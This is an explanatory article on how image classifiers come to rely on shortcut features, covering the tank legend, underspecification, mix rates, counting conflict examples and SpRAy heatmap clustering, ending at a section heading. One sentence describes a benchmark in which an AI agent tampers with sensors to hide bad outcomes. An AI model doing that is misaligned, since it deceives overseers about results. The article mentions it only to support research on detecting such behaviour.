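# Finding out which features a trained classifier relies on, using unlabelled data

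## Why a classifier can be accurate without using the intended feature

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "tank" and "no tank", or chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy". Engineers usually make one by machine learning. They collect examples, label each with its category, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. The labels record the category of each example but not the reason for it. If all the photographs with tanks are bright and the rest are dark, a program that measures brightness will match the labels exactly as well as one that recognises tanks. Classifiers for hospital scans and animal photographs have turned out to work in roughly this way. Researchers try to establish which property of the input a trained classifier relies on, and which other properties would have fitted the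 same labels. Additional unlabelled examples, which are often cheap to collect, can help with both.

### The tank legend

The standard illustration is a story about the American military. In Fraser's (1998) version, a Pentagon research team took 100 photographs of tanks hiding behind trees and 100 of trees alone. The team trained a neural network (a program with many adjustable numerical weights) on half of each group and locked the other half in a vault. The network then classified every photograph from the vault correctly. The Pentagon was a little suspicious and commissioned a new set of photographs, on which the network's results were random. Eventually someone noticed that the team had taken all the original tank photographs on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny day, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

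The tank story probably never happened. Fraser allows that it "might be apocryphal", and Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects several decades of versions that contradict each other on almost every detail. The earliest printed version in that collection is from *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), which calls the story a legend and reverses the weather, with sun for the tanks and cloud for the empty woods. In 2011 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, told a version in which one group of pictures was slightly darker because two rolls of film had been developed differently. In another version, the angle of the shadows differed because the photographer took the pictures with tanks in the morning and those without tanks after lunch. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in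 place of the network.

Jeff Kaufman looked for the story's source in his post *Detecting Tanks* (2015) and found it telling that nobody had ever come forward to correct the story, although many people would have worked on such a project. Branwen's best guess is that the story began with a question from the audience at a talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks in a picture. He stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously sunny and the other cloudy, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim.

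Fredkin did not report that anyone had checked. Branwen conjectures that the talk concerned the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a tank recogniser for aerial photographs in 1964. If he is right, the real system probably did not fail this way, because the project's preliminary studies had already favoured a filter that keeps edges and discards absolute brightness, and Kanal remembered the method working well enough that the Army classified the final reports.

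Branwen would prefer that people stop telling the story, and doubts that it could easily happen today. Programmers now commonly standardise the brightness of images before training, and randomly brighten or darken them during training. They also tend to start with a network that has already learned about edges and shapes from a large and varied collection of images, which should make it hard for the network to rely on brightness alone.

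### The re-creation

A 2022 experiment at the company Aligned AI bears on that guess. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman set out to build the tank detector from the legend. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days. (In the version they quote from Fraser, the tanks were photographed on cloudy days instead.) They then took CLIP, a model already trained to match images with captions, and fine-tuned its vision network on these pictures, which means they continued its training on the new task.

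Leask and colleagues' classifier separated its training pictures of tanks and forests perfectly. When they sorted 30 of these pictures by the classifier's certainty that they showed a tank, all the tanks were at one end and all the forests at the other. They then collected similar unlabelled pictures in which brightness and tanks were less correlated, chose 30 at random, and sorted them the same way. Tanks and forests were no longer separated, and most of the pictures at the tank end had no tank. They concluded that the classifier relied on brightness.

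They then ran an algorithm that searched for another way to explain the original labels. It found a second feature and produced a classifier based on it. To see how the two classifiers differed, they searched the unlabelled pictures for the two on which the classifiers disagreed most: one that the old classifier most confidently classified as a tank and the new one as a forest, and one for which the reverse held. These two pictures were enough to show the difference. If the old classifier goes by brightness and the new one by tanks, the pictures show a bright forest without a tank and a dark scene with one. The second classifier also sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly.

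This is thin evidence. In their post, Leask and colleagues gave no accuracy figures, number of pictures or description of the algorithm. A reader who asked for technical details was told they would appear in a forthcoming paper. Armstrong and Gorman, with other colleagues, later published an algorithm for this purpose, called ACE. The conclusion that the classifier used brightness is an interpretation of a row of pictures. Nobody reports darkening a tank photograph to see whether the output changes, and bright tank pictures may differ from dark forest pictures in other ways, such as how much open ground they show.

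Still, an extensively pretrained network did fail in roughly the way the legend describes. This is only weak evidence against Branwen's guess, because Branwen had a different type of network in mind and assumed the usual precautions, while Leask and colleagues built their collection to provoke the failure. More usefully, they point out in their post that the unlabelled pictures both helped to generate a new explanation of the labels and showed what the old classifier had been doing.

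### What the labels leave open

A *feature* is a property of an input that could be used to predict the label, such as brightness or the presence of a tank. A classifier *relies* on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the classifier's output. The *labelled set* contains the labelled inputs the classifier was trained on, here the bright tanks and the dark forests. The *unlabelled pool* contains other inputs, without labels, and ideally includes some dark tanks and bright forests. A *hypothesis* is one rule that fits the labelled set, together with the classifier that implements it. Two features have *complete correlation* if they always occur together in the labelled set, as brightness and tanks did.

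Two yes-or-no features make four kinds of picture. Under complete correlation the labelled set contains only two of the four, and a rule that gets those two right may do anything at all on the others. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 rules with a perfect score:

| Rule for answering "tank" | Bright forest, no tank | Dark scene with a tank |
|---|---|---|
| The picture contains a tank | no tank | tank |
| The picture is bright | tank | no tank |
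| It contains a tank and is bright | no tank | no tank |
| It contains a tank or is bright | tank | tank |

The number of rules that fit the labelled data grows quickly with the number of correlated features. If *n* features are completely correlated, the labelled set is missing 2ⁿ − 2 kinds of picture, so 2 to the power of (2ⁿ − 2) rules fit it. With three features, that is 64 rules. Adding another thousand pictures of bright tanks and dark forests would not rule out any of them, because all the rules agree on such pictures. This situation, in which several different hypotheses fit the labelled data equally well, is called *underspecification*.

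It also explains why testing on the photographs in Fraser's vault did not reveal the problem. Testing on held-out data is the normal way to check a classifier, and it is good at detecting memorisation of individual examples, but the vault photographs contained the same correlation as the training photographs. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this on a small scale in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three give the same answers on new images made in the same way. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects, the network dropped to random guessing, so it had been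 using position.

Retraining can also expose underspecification. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) describes this as models performing alike on familiar data but diverging on unfamiliar data. It cites an earlier finding that changing the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training) can be enough to cause the divergence. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had already pointed out in 1992 that networks with the same training cases but different starting configurations could agree on all those cases and differ completely on new inputs. They saw this as a reason to distrust any particular network's answer to a new case.

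A *shortcut* is an unintended feature that predicts the label in the labelled set but fails elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Brightness was a shortcut because the people in the story wanted to detect tanks. If they had wanted a weather sensor, the tanks would have been the shortcut.

### Why training settles on brightness

Trained networks tend to use the feature that is easiest to learn and neglect others that predict equally well, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. If brightness and the presence of a tank predict the label equally well, a network is more likely to use brightness, because measuring it only requires averaging the pixels, whereas recognising a half-hidden tank requires detecting edges, parts and their arrangement. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) lists texture, background, objects that tend to appear alongside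 the target, and traces of the equipment that took the picture as the features this bias usually favours in image classification.

The last of these makes Minsky's version of the legend, with its two rolls of film, seem more plausible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint marks that JPEG compression leaves in a photograph. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then trained a network on several copies of the collection, varying the share of images that got their category's setting rather than a random one. As that share rose towards 100%, accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell, noticeably once the correlation was strong, while accuracy on test photographs compressed by the same scheme rose.

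In this experiment, about 45 categories shared each compression setting, so compression alone could not identify the category, and the objects were still present in every picture. Training still shifted the classifier towards the compression marks, which Stojnić and colleagues attribute to the marks being simpler than the content. Such correlations also arise without anyone planting them. In a large web collection, pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

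Which feature is easiest to learn depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on stars and moons that had a separate weight for every position in the image. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have used position as a shortcut. Branwen's reasons for doubting the tank story are similar, and they are better reasons to expect a different shortcut than to expect none.

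Making models larger has not solved the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 publicly available CLIP-type models, which classify a picture by finding the caption that matches it best. In one of the tests, UrbanCars, the model must classify a car as a city or country type. Each image shows a car pasted onto a city or country background with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so a country car may appear in a street beside a traffic light. Sarridis and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of car, background and object that it classifies worst.

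Larger models tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between number of parameters and accuracy. Size had essentially no correlation with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.05). Two models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, about 83%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%. The lower figure is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so the surroundings in those pictures must have been misleading the model. In comparisons where only model size changed, going up a size lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.2 points on average. But accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so the safer conclusion is that size does not help. More training data and better curated data were both associated with higher worst-group accuracy. None of the models had more than 3.6 billion parameters, so the result covers openly available image models,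 not the largest commercial systems.

### Three questions about a trained classifier

It is easy to confuse the questions of which feature the classifier uses, which other features would have fitted the same labels, and which feature the people who chose the labels intended.

A classifier's outputs show which feature it uses if it is tested on inputs for which the candidate features imply different answers. For example, the tank detector's answers for a dark picture of a tank and a bright picture of a forest together match only one row of the table above. This test needs no labels, because someone has to recognise that a picture is dark and contains a tank, but nobody has to decide which answer is correct.

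A correlation in the labelled set shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the classifier uses it. Finding information inside the network doesn't show this either, because that information may play no part in the decision. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses this point for medical images, where a network's internal representation often reveals which hospital a scan came from. It describes an experiment on a network for pathology images, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing most of the hospital information cut the score for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the score for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

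A classifier's outputs are not enough to find the other features that would have fitted its training labels. A tank detector that relies only on brightness gives the same outputs whether or not the training set contained tanks it could have learned from. Finding those other features requires searching for another rule that fits the labelled set, as Leask and colleagues did with their second classifier. Running both rules on the unlabelled pool then shows where they disagree.

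No amount of either kind of data reveals what the labels were for. Dreyfus and Dreyfus noted that one could say the network in the legend had failed to generalise, or equally well that it had been using a different definition of "the same type" all along. Leask and colleagues could call their second hypothesis "clearly correct" because they knew what a tank detector is supposed to detect. That knowledge has to come from outside the data, though sometimes very little of it is needed. For example, someone who knows the purpose can choose among the four rules in the table by labelling two pictures, one dark tank and one bright forest.

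## Choosing the unlabelled data and counting which feature the classifier follows

A test can show whether a tank detector relies on brightness or on tanks only if it includes pictures for which the two features predict different labels. When the features are completely correlated in the labelled data, that data contains no such pictures, so they have to come from an unlabelled pool. What the test can reveal therefore depends on which pictures are in the pool.

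### Hypotheses that the labelled set cannot separate

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, make the problem precise by defining a near-optimal set. Let F be all the classifiers that a given type of network could become through training. Let L(f) be the error rate of a classifier f on inputs from the same source as the labelled set (the definition also allows other measures of error). For a small number ε, such as 0.01, the near-optimal set is

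F(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε },

or in words, all the classifiers whose error rate is at most ε.

Any two classifiers in this set give nearly the same answers on data like the labelled examples. With two categories, one of them must be wrong wherever they differ, so if each is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, they differ on at most 2%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) says that engineers therefore often treat such classifiers as interchangeable, and identifies underspecification as a key reason why models behave badly in the real world.

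The near-optimal set is too large to search directly, since a network's weights can take infinitely many values. Lee and colleagues therefore use an unlabelled pool D to sort the classifiers in this set into groups. Two classifiers f and g are in the same group if f(x) = g(x) for every input x in D. The set of these groups, written F(D, ε), is the near-optimal set relative to the pool. With n inputs in the pool and two categories, there are at most 2ⁿ groups.

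For example, four rules fit the tank labels: "contains a tank", "is bright", "both" and "either". If the pool contains only bright tanks and dark forests, all four fall into one group. Adding one dark tank splits them into two pairs, because "contains a tank" and "either" output "tank" while the other two output "no tank". Then adding one bright forest splits each pair, so each rule has its own group.

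However, the groups depend on the pool. Two classifiers in the same group can rely on different features that agree on every input in D, and another pool might separate them. Lee and colleagues accept this and treat the pool as a way to specify which differences between classifiers matter to the user.

### The mix rate

A *conflict example* is an input on which two candidate features point to different labels, such as a dark photograph of a tank. The *mix rate* is the share of conflict examples in the unlabelled pool. Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduced the term "mix rate", along with pictures of faces that have the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always carry "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of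 expression and word. If 10% of them show a smiling face with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY", the mix rate is 10%.

Other papers measure how often the features agree rather than how often they disagree. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which the shortcut and the intended feature agree. For two features, this is one minus the mix rate. As the ratio approaches 1, the two hypotheses become impossible to tell apart on the pool.

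Low mix rates are common in research datasets. Waterbirds, a standard test, consists of photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Based on Lee and colleagues' counts, 240 of its 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background, a mix rate of 5%.

With more than two features, a single mix rate doesn't show which features disagree. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the mix rate as the probability that at least two of the features disagree. If the features are brightness, tanks and caterpillar tracks on the ground, a pool could have a mix rate of 40% because brightness often disagrees with the other two, even if tanks and tracks never appear without each other. The paper therefore also defines a separate rate for each combination of features, and these are the rates to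 check.

With enough categories, one picture can separate several features. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier with three categories, trained on objects whose size, shape and colour always go together. A small blue triangle then has the size of category 1, the shape of category 2 and the colour of category 3, so the classifier's output shows which feature it followed. This can't work with two categories, because at least two of the three features must match the same category. In that case, the pool needs conflict examples for each pair of features.

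### Counting on a balanced pool

The numbers in the following example are invented. A pool of 400 photographs contains 100 of each kind, which gives a mix rate of 50%. A tank detector produces these outputs:

| Photographs (100 of each) | Output "tank" | Output "no tank" | Agrees with brightness | Agrees with tank presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, with a tank | 92 | 8 | 92 | 92 |
| Bright, no tank | 85 | 15 | 85 | 15 |
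| Dark, with a tank | 14 | 86 | 86 | 14 |
| Dark, no tank | 6 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Total | 197 | 203 | 357 | 215 |

The detector agrees with brightness when it outputs "tank" for a bright photograph or "no tank" for a dark one. It does so on 357 of the 400 photographs (89%). It agrees with tank presence on 215 (54%), barely better than chance. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends essentially this procedure of annotating test examples for each candidate feature, then computing the classifier's accuracy against each set of annotations.

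Half of these photographs can't show which feature the detector follows, because brightness and tank presence imply the same answer on bright tanks and dark empty scenes. On the 200 conflict examples, the detector follows brightness 171 times (85 + 86) and tank presence 29 times.

It can also help to measure how much each feature shifts the output. Among photographs with a tank, the detector outputs "tank" for 92% of the bright ones and 14% of the dark ones, a difference of 78 percentage points. Among photographs without a tank, the rates are 85% and 6%, a difference of 79 points. Brightness therefore shifts the rate by 78.5 points on average. Tank presence shifts it by an average of 7.5 points, from 85% to 92% in bright photographs and from 6% to 14% in dark ones.

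Subtracting one shift from the other gives a single score, here 0.785 − 0.075 = 0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use a score of this form in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They test each network on 900 artificial inputs, one for each combination of 30 values of one feature and 30 of the other. They also subtract the statistically best classifier's score. Neither feature in their data predicts the label perfectly, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, and only the excess counts as a bias.

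### What a low mix rate does to the counts

With a mix rate of 5%, the pool of 400 would contain 190 bright tanks, 190 dark empty scenes, and 10 of each kind of conflict example. If the detector behaves on each kind of photograph as before, it will agree with brightness on about 370 photographs (93%) and with tank presence on about 356 (89%). Anyone who measured only agreement with tank presence would think that the tank detector worked.

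The detector still follows brightness on about 17 of the 20 conflict examples, which someone can see by examining those examples separately. But 20 examples give an imprecise estimate of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval is 64% to 95% for 17 out of 20, compared with 80% to 90% for 171 out of 200.

The next table shows how the invented detector would score at different mix rates. It also shows the average number of randomly chosen photographs needed to get 30 conflict examples, which is 30 divided by the mix rate.

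| Mix rate | Agrees with brightness | Agrees with tank presence | Photographs needed for 30 conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 54% | 60 |
| 25% | 91% | 73% | 120 |
| 10% | 92% | 85% | 300 |
| 5% | 93% | 89% | 600 |
| 1% | 93% | 92% | 3,000 |

Thirty conflict examples is a small sample, but enough to detect a strong preference. If a classifier followed each feature half the time, only about 4% of tests would give a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9. The last column gives averages, so a random sample of that size will often contain slightly fewer than 30 conflict examples. At low mix rates, collecting about a third more photographs gives a 95% chance of getting at least 30. Leask and colleagues displayed 30 random photographs from their unlabelled pool. At a mix rate of 5%, a sample that small would have about a one in five chance of containing no conflict examples.

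The simplest way to estimate an unknown mix rate is to annotate a random sample. If 300 photographs contain no conflict example, the mix rate is probably below 1%. Daniels and colleagues propose a method that needs no annotation. Their training algorithm requires a guess at the minimum mix rate, so they run it with a range of guesses and look for the point where the fit on held-out data gets clearly worse. This gave a very strong signal on artificial images and a moderately strong one on realistic images. But they chose the cut-off knowing the true mix rates, so the cut-off might not work on new data.

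The mix rate also matters for training, because each method of finding a second hypothesis works best at particular mix rates.

### More than two categories

With two categories, a classifier that doesn't follow one feature on a conflict example must be following the other, but with more categories it may follow neither. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) deals with this by using images whose object and texture belong to different categories, and reporting separately how often the output matches the object and how often it matches the texture. It also combines these two figures and a third into a single shortcut score, but bases no conclusions on that score because its parts overlap.

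It helps to report separately how often the classifier follows each feature. The best-known test of this kind uses 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The usual score is the number of outputs that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that matches the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same score as one that matches them on 80% and 20%. A model's score can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures.

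The result also depends on which output categories are considered. Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. When they considered every category, the networks' first choice matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. When they allowed only the categories used in the test, as is customary, the figures were 20% and 30%. Taking these averages at face value, shape's share of the matches is 16% with all categories and 40% with only the test's categories.

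### What outputs alone cannot identify

Counting cannot separate features that are still correlated in the pool. After Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects in their images, the moons were still smaller than the stars. If their network had still told the two apart, it could have been using either shape or the number of white pixels. Separating those two features would have required another set of images with objects of random size.

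A pool may also contain only one of the two kinds of conflict example. Daniels and colleagues worked with a benchmark in which an AI agent can tamper with sensors to hide a bad outcome but never tampers when the outcome is good, so there are good readings with bad outcomes but no bad readings with good outcomes. In the tank example, a pool with bright forests but no dark tanks can show that a detector outputs "tank" for bright forests, but not whether it would recognise a tank in the dark.

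Agreement with a feature also doesn't show that the classifier relies on it, because counting does not hold the rest of the picture fixed. The 78.5-point gap in the invented example comes from comparing different photographs, and the bright ones may also show more open sky or have sharper shadows. A detector that responded only to visible sky could produce the same table. This is less of a problem for Hermann and colleagues, because they construct each artificial input from only the two features, so two inputs with the same value of one feature differ only in the other. With real photographs, the way to get closer to this is to edit them.

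A classifier can also use a mixture of features, and overall agreement doesn't show what kind of mixture it is. On a balanced pool, three different detectors would each agree with each feature 75% of the time: one that outputs "tank" only for bright photographs with tanks, one that outputs "tank" if either feature is present, and one that follows a randomly chosen feature each time. All three also follow brightness on half of the conflict examples. The individual rows distinguish them, which is a good reason to publish all four. For bright empty scenes and for dark tanks, the first detector never outputs "tank", the second always does, and the third does so half of the time.

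Scimeca and colleagues prove that if a classifier agrees perfectly with one feature on a balanced pool with L categories, it will agree with each of the others at the chance rate, 1/L. On simple coloured shapes with three categories, two of their three types of network agreed with colour nearly 100% of the time and with the other features about 33% of the time. The results were harder to interpret when they trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity always went together. These networks tended to follow ethnicity most, then gender, then age, but no single feature accounted for their perfect accuracy on faces where all three matched. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks were using a further feature that nobody had annotated.

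That explanation may be right, but a mixture of the three known features could produce similar results. With two categories, a classifier that took a majority vote among age, gender and ethnicity would also classify every face correctly when all three agreed, and on a balanced pool it would agree with each feature only 75% of the time. To decide between these explanations, one could compare the classifier's outputs for faces with the same combination of the three features. A fixed vote would give all of them the same output. If the outputs vary, something else is influencing them, though this may only be variation that the coarse annotations miss, such as differences in age among faces labelled "young".

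### Who has to annotate what

Counting requires someone to annotate every candidate feature on at least the conflict examples. The need for these labels is the main practical obstacle, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the availability of labels for all possible features a very strong assumption. The count also leaves out any feature that nobody has thought of.

Annotators do not have to decide which answer is right, but this saves little work if tanks turn out to be the intended feature, because recording which photographs contain a tank is then equivalent to labelling their classes. A program can measure brightness by averaging the pixels, so annotators do not have to record it.

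Annotating only the feature that is easier to label is rarely enough. Suppose a hospital knows which scanner took each X-ray but not which patients have pneumonia. If the classifier outputs "pneumonia" more often for one scanner, it may be responding to the scanner, or that scanner may be in a ward where more patients have pneumonia. Distinguishing these explanations requires annotating both the scanner and whether the patient has pneumonia.

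A feature that is easy to compute can still be used to decide which photographs to annotate. Someone who wants more dark tanks can have a program pick out the dark photographs and look for tanks only in those. But choosing photographs by the classifier's own output would bias the count. If an annotator looks only at dark photographs that the detector labelled "tank", every dark tank they find will seem to show that the detector recognises tanks. For the same reason, the two photographs on which Leask and colleagues' classifiers disagreed most help show how the classifiers differ, but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

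Which examples count as conflicts also depends on the suspected feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the example of a cat detector trained on pictures in which cats, dogs and people usually appear together. A picture with a cat and a dog but no person is a conflict example if the detector relies on people, but not if it relies on dogs, because the dog still leads it to the right answer.

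### Where to get a pool

Inputs from actual use accumulate without extra effort, and they are the most relevant because their mix rate determines how much harm a shortcut does. If the intended feature was tanks, the invented detector would be wrong about 11% of the time at a mix rate of 5%, and 46% of the time at 50%. However, such data may not exist before the classifier is in service, and conflict examples may be rare in it even though they may be the cases that matter most. Lee and colleagues describe a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can use the drain to recognise the condition, but it will then do worse on untreated patients, the ones it is supposed to find.

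Data from other sites can help when a shortcut depends on practices specific to the original sites. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well whether a patient had pneumonia from how common the disease was there. More scans from the original hospitals would not have exposed this if the tokens and pneumonia rates stayed the same. Unlabelled data from other sites can be plentiful. Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours, includes about 600,000 unlabelled images from a hospital that does not appear in its 456,000 labelled images.

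But another hospital differs in many ways at once, such as its equipment and patients, so a change in the classifier's behaviour there doesn't show which difference caused it. The new hospital may also lack conflict examples. If doctors there also insert drains before taking the X-ray, drains and collapsed lungs will still appear together.

Collecting the data deliberately lets the collector control the mix rate. For example, they can photograph tanks at dusk and empty fields at noon until all four kinds of photograph are equally common, so that 60 photographs include 30 conflict examples. This only works for features that somebody already suspects, and the collector can introduce a new correlation while removing the old one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes a fish classifier trained on pictures of fish in fishermen's hands. Adding pictures of fish in water breaks the correlation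 between fish and fishermen but introduces one between fish and water.

Collected or constructed examples can also differ so much from the training data that they reveal behaviour that never matters in use. The images that combine one object's shape with another's texture have this problem. They were a compromise, used because simpler stimuli such as sketches were too unfamiliar to standard convolutional networks. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, the participants agreed poorly on the textures, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If neither people nor networks can reliably recognise a texture, a network's failure to follow it is weak evidence of how the network classifies ordinary photographs.

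A balanced collection gives reasonably precise output rates for each of the four kinds of photograph, including the rare ones, and a sample from actual use shows how common each kind is. Multiplying the output rates by these frequencies estimates how often the classifier will follow the shortcut to a wrong answer in practice, provided that the dark tanks photographed for the collection resemble those that appear in actual use.

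## Describing what the classifier responds to

Someone has to think of brightness before they can count how often a tank detector's predictions follow it. When nobody has a feature in mind, the usual approach is to divide inputs into groups that the classifier treats differently, then have a person or a language model look for what the members of each group have in common.

### Sorting by score

The easiest way to form the groups is to run the classifier once on every input in the pool. Most classifiers compute a score for each category before giving an answer, and a higher score means greater confidence. A researcher can sort the pictures by their score for "tank" and compare the highest-scoring ones with the lowest-scoring ones, as Leask and colleagues did with 30 pictures. This requires no labels and no access to the network's internals.

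A larger pool makes it possible to compare larger groups. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used existing scores for how well people remembered photographs to compare the top quarter with the bottom quarter. The memorable photographs more often showed people, close-ups and humorous scenes, while the forgettable ones more often showed landscapes and cities. The same method works with a classifier's scores, by comparing the images it scores highest with those it scores lowest.

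The result depends heavily on the mix rate. In the balanced pool of 400 photographs, 90% of the photographs that the invented detector classifies as tanks are bright and 54% contain a tank. Of the rest, 11% are bright and 46% contain a tank. Anyone comparing the two groups would notice the difference in brightness. At a mix rate of 5%, 93% of the photographs it classifies as tanks are bright and 90% contain a tank, compared with 8% and 12% of the rest. Most people would then see tanks in one group and forests in the other, and conclude that the detector worked.

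### Blurring the inputs

Another method divides the inputs by running the classifier twice on each one. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, starts from a network that has finished learning its training images. Kumar hypothesises that such a network classifies most images by a shared rule, such as "water in the background means a water bird", and memorises the exceptions one by one. Altering an image should be more likely to change a memorised answer. The procedure therefore runs the network on each training image and on a blurred copy, and flags the image if the answer changes.

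On Waterbirds, the procedure flagged about 70% of the birds on the wrong background, compared with 7.3% of land birds on land and 3.5% of water birds on water. Because far more birds are on their usual background, only 169 of the 462 flagged images (37%) showed a bird on the wrong one. A person comparing the flagged and unflagged images would probably still notice the difference, since by Kumar's figures about half of the flagged water birds are on land, compared with under 2% of the unflagged ones.

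Kumar uses the flags to retrain the network, not to describe what it responds to. Sampling flagged and unflagged images of each category equally often raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Balancing the true groups in the same way gave 85.8%. Accuracy for land birds on water improved less, from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% using the true groups. These results come from one dataset, one training run and one blur setting.

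The method may not depend on memorisation. The blur destroyed fine detail but left coarse structure and colour, so it may have removed much of the bird while leaving the background recognisable. A network that used both would then change its answer when a bird on the wrong background was blurred, whether or not it had memorised that image. Trying the method on an unlabelled pool would help to decide between these explanations, because the network has not memorised any of those images. If the method works because the blur removes the bird, it will work only for shortcuts that survive blurring, which a small mark in the corner of a photograph would not. If the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the label, the training set also contains no exceptions to flag.

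### Clustering heatmaps

A heatmap shows how much each part of an input contributed to the classifier's output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compute heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) LRP starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, according to the rule

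Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the amount that unit j received from the layers above it, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j. For example, if a unit received 10 points and three units below it contributed 3, 1 and 1 to its activity, they receive 6, 2 and 2 points. At the end, each pixel has a score, and the scores add up to the classifier's output.

Looking through thousands of heatmaps is slow, and a shortcut may be present in only some of the images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps:

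1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, and shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair of heatmaps, for instance as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical heatmaps and approaches 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls.
3. Put the similarities into a matrix S and compute the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹S, where D is a diagonal matrix of the row totals of S. If the heatmaps formed k groups with no similarity between groups, exactly k eigenvalues would be zero. In practice, a large jump after the k smallest eigenvalues suggests k clusters.
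4. Use the eigenvectors for those k eigenvalues to describe each heatmap by k numbers, and group the heatmaps with an ordinary clustering algorithm.
5. Have a person look at the clusters and work out what each has in common.

None of these steps uses labels, so SpRAy can run on an unlabelled pool.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier, trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They found four clusters among the pictures that it classified as horses. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one cluster, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and a copyright tag in the corner of the picture in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. About a fifth of the collection's horse pictures had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed although many researchers had used the collection.

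SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps. A neural network trained on similar photographs accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

Later work has adapted the procedure. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) ranks categories by the jumps in the eigenvalues, which helps a person decide which to inspect first. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans, clustering the scans themselves as well as the heatmaps.

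A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but not which of their properties matters. If it highlights the sky in a tank photograph, the classifier might be responding to brightness, colour or the absence of trees.

### How SpRAy copes with rare exceptions

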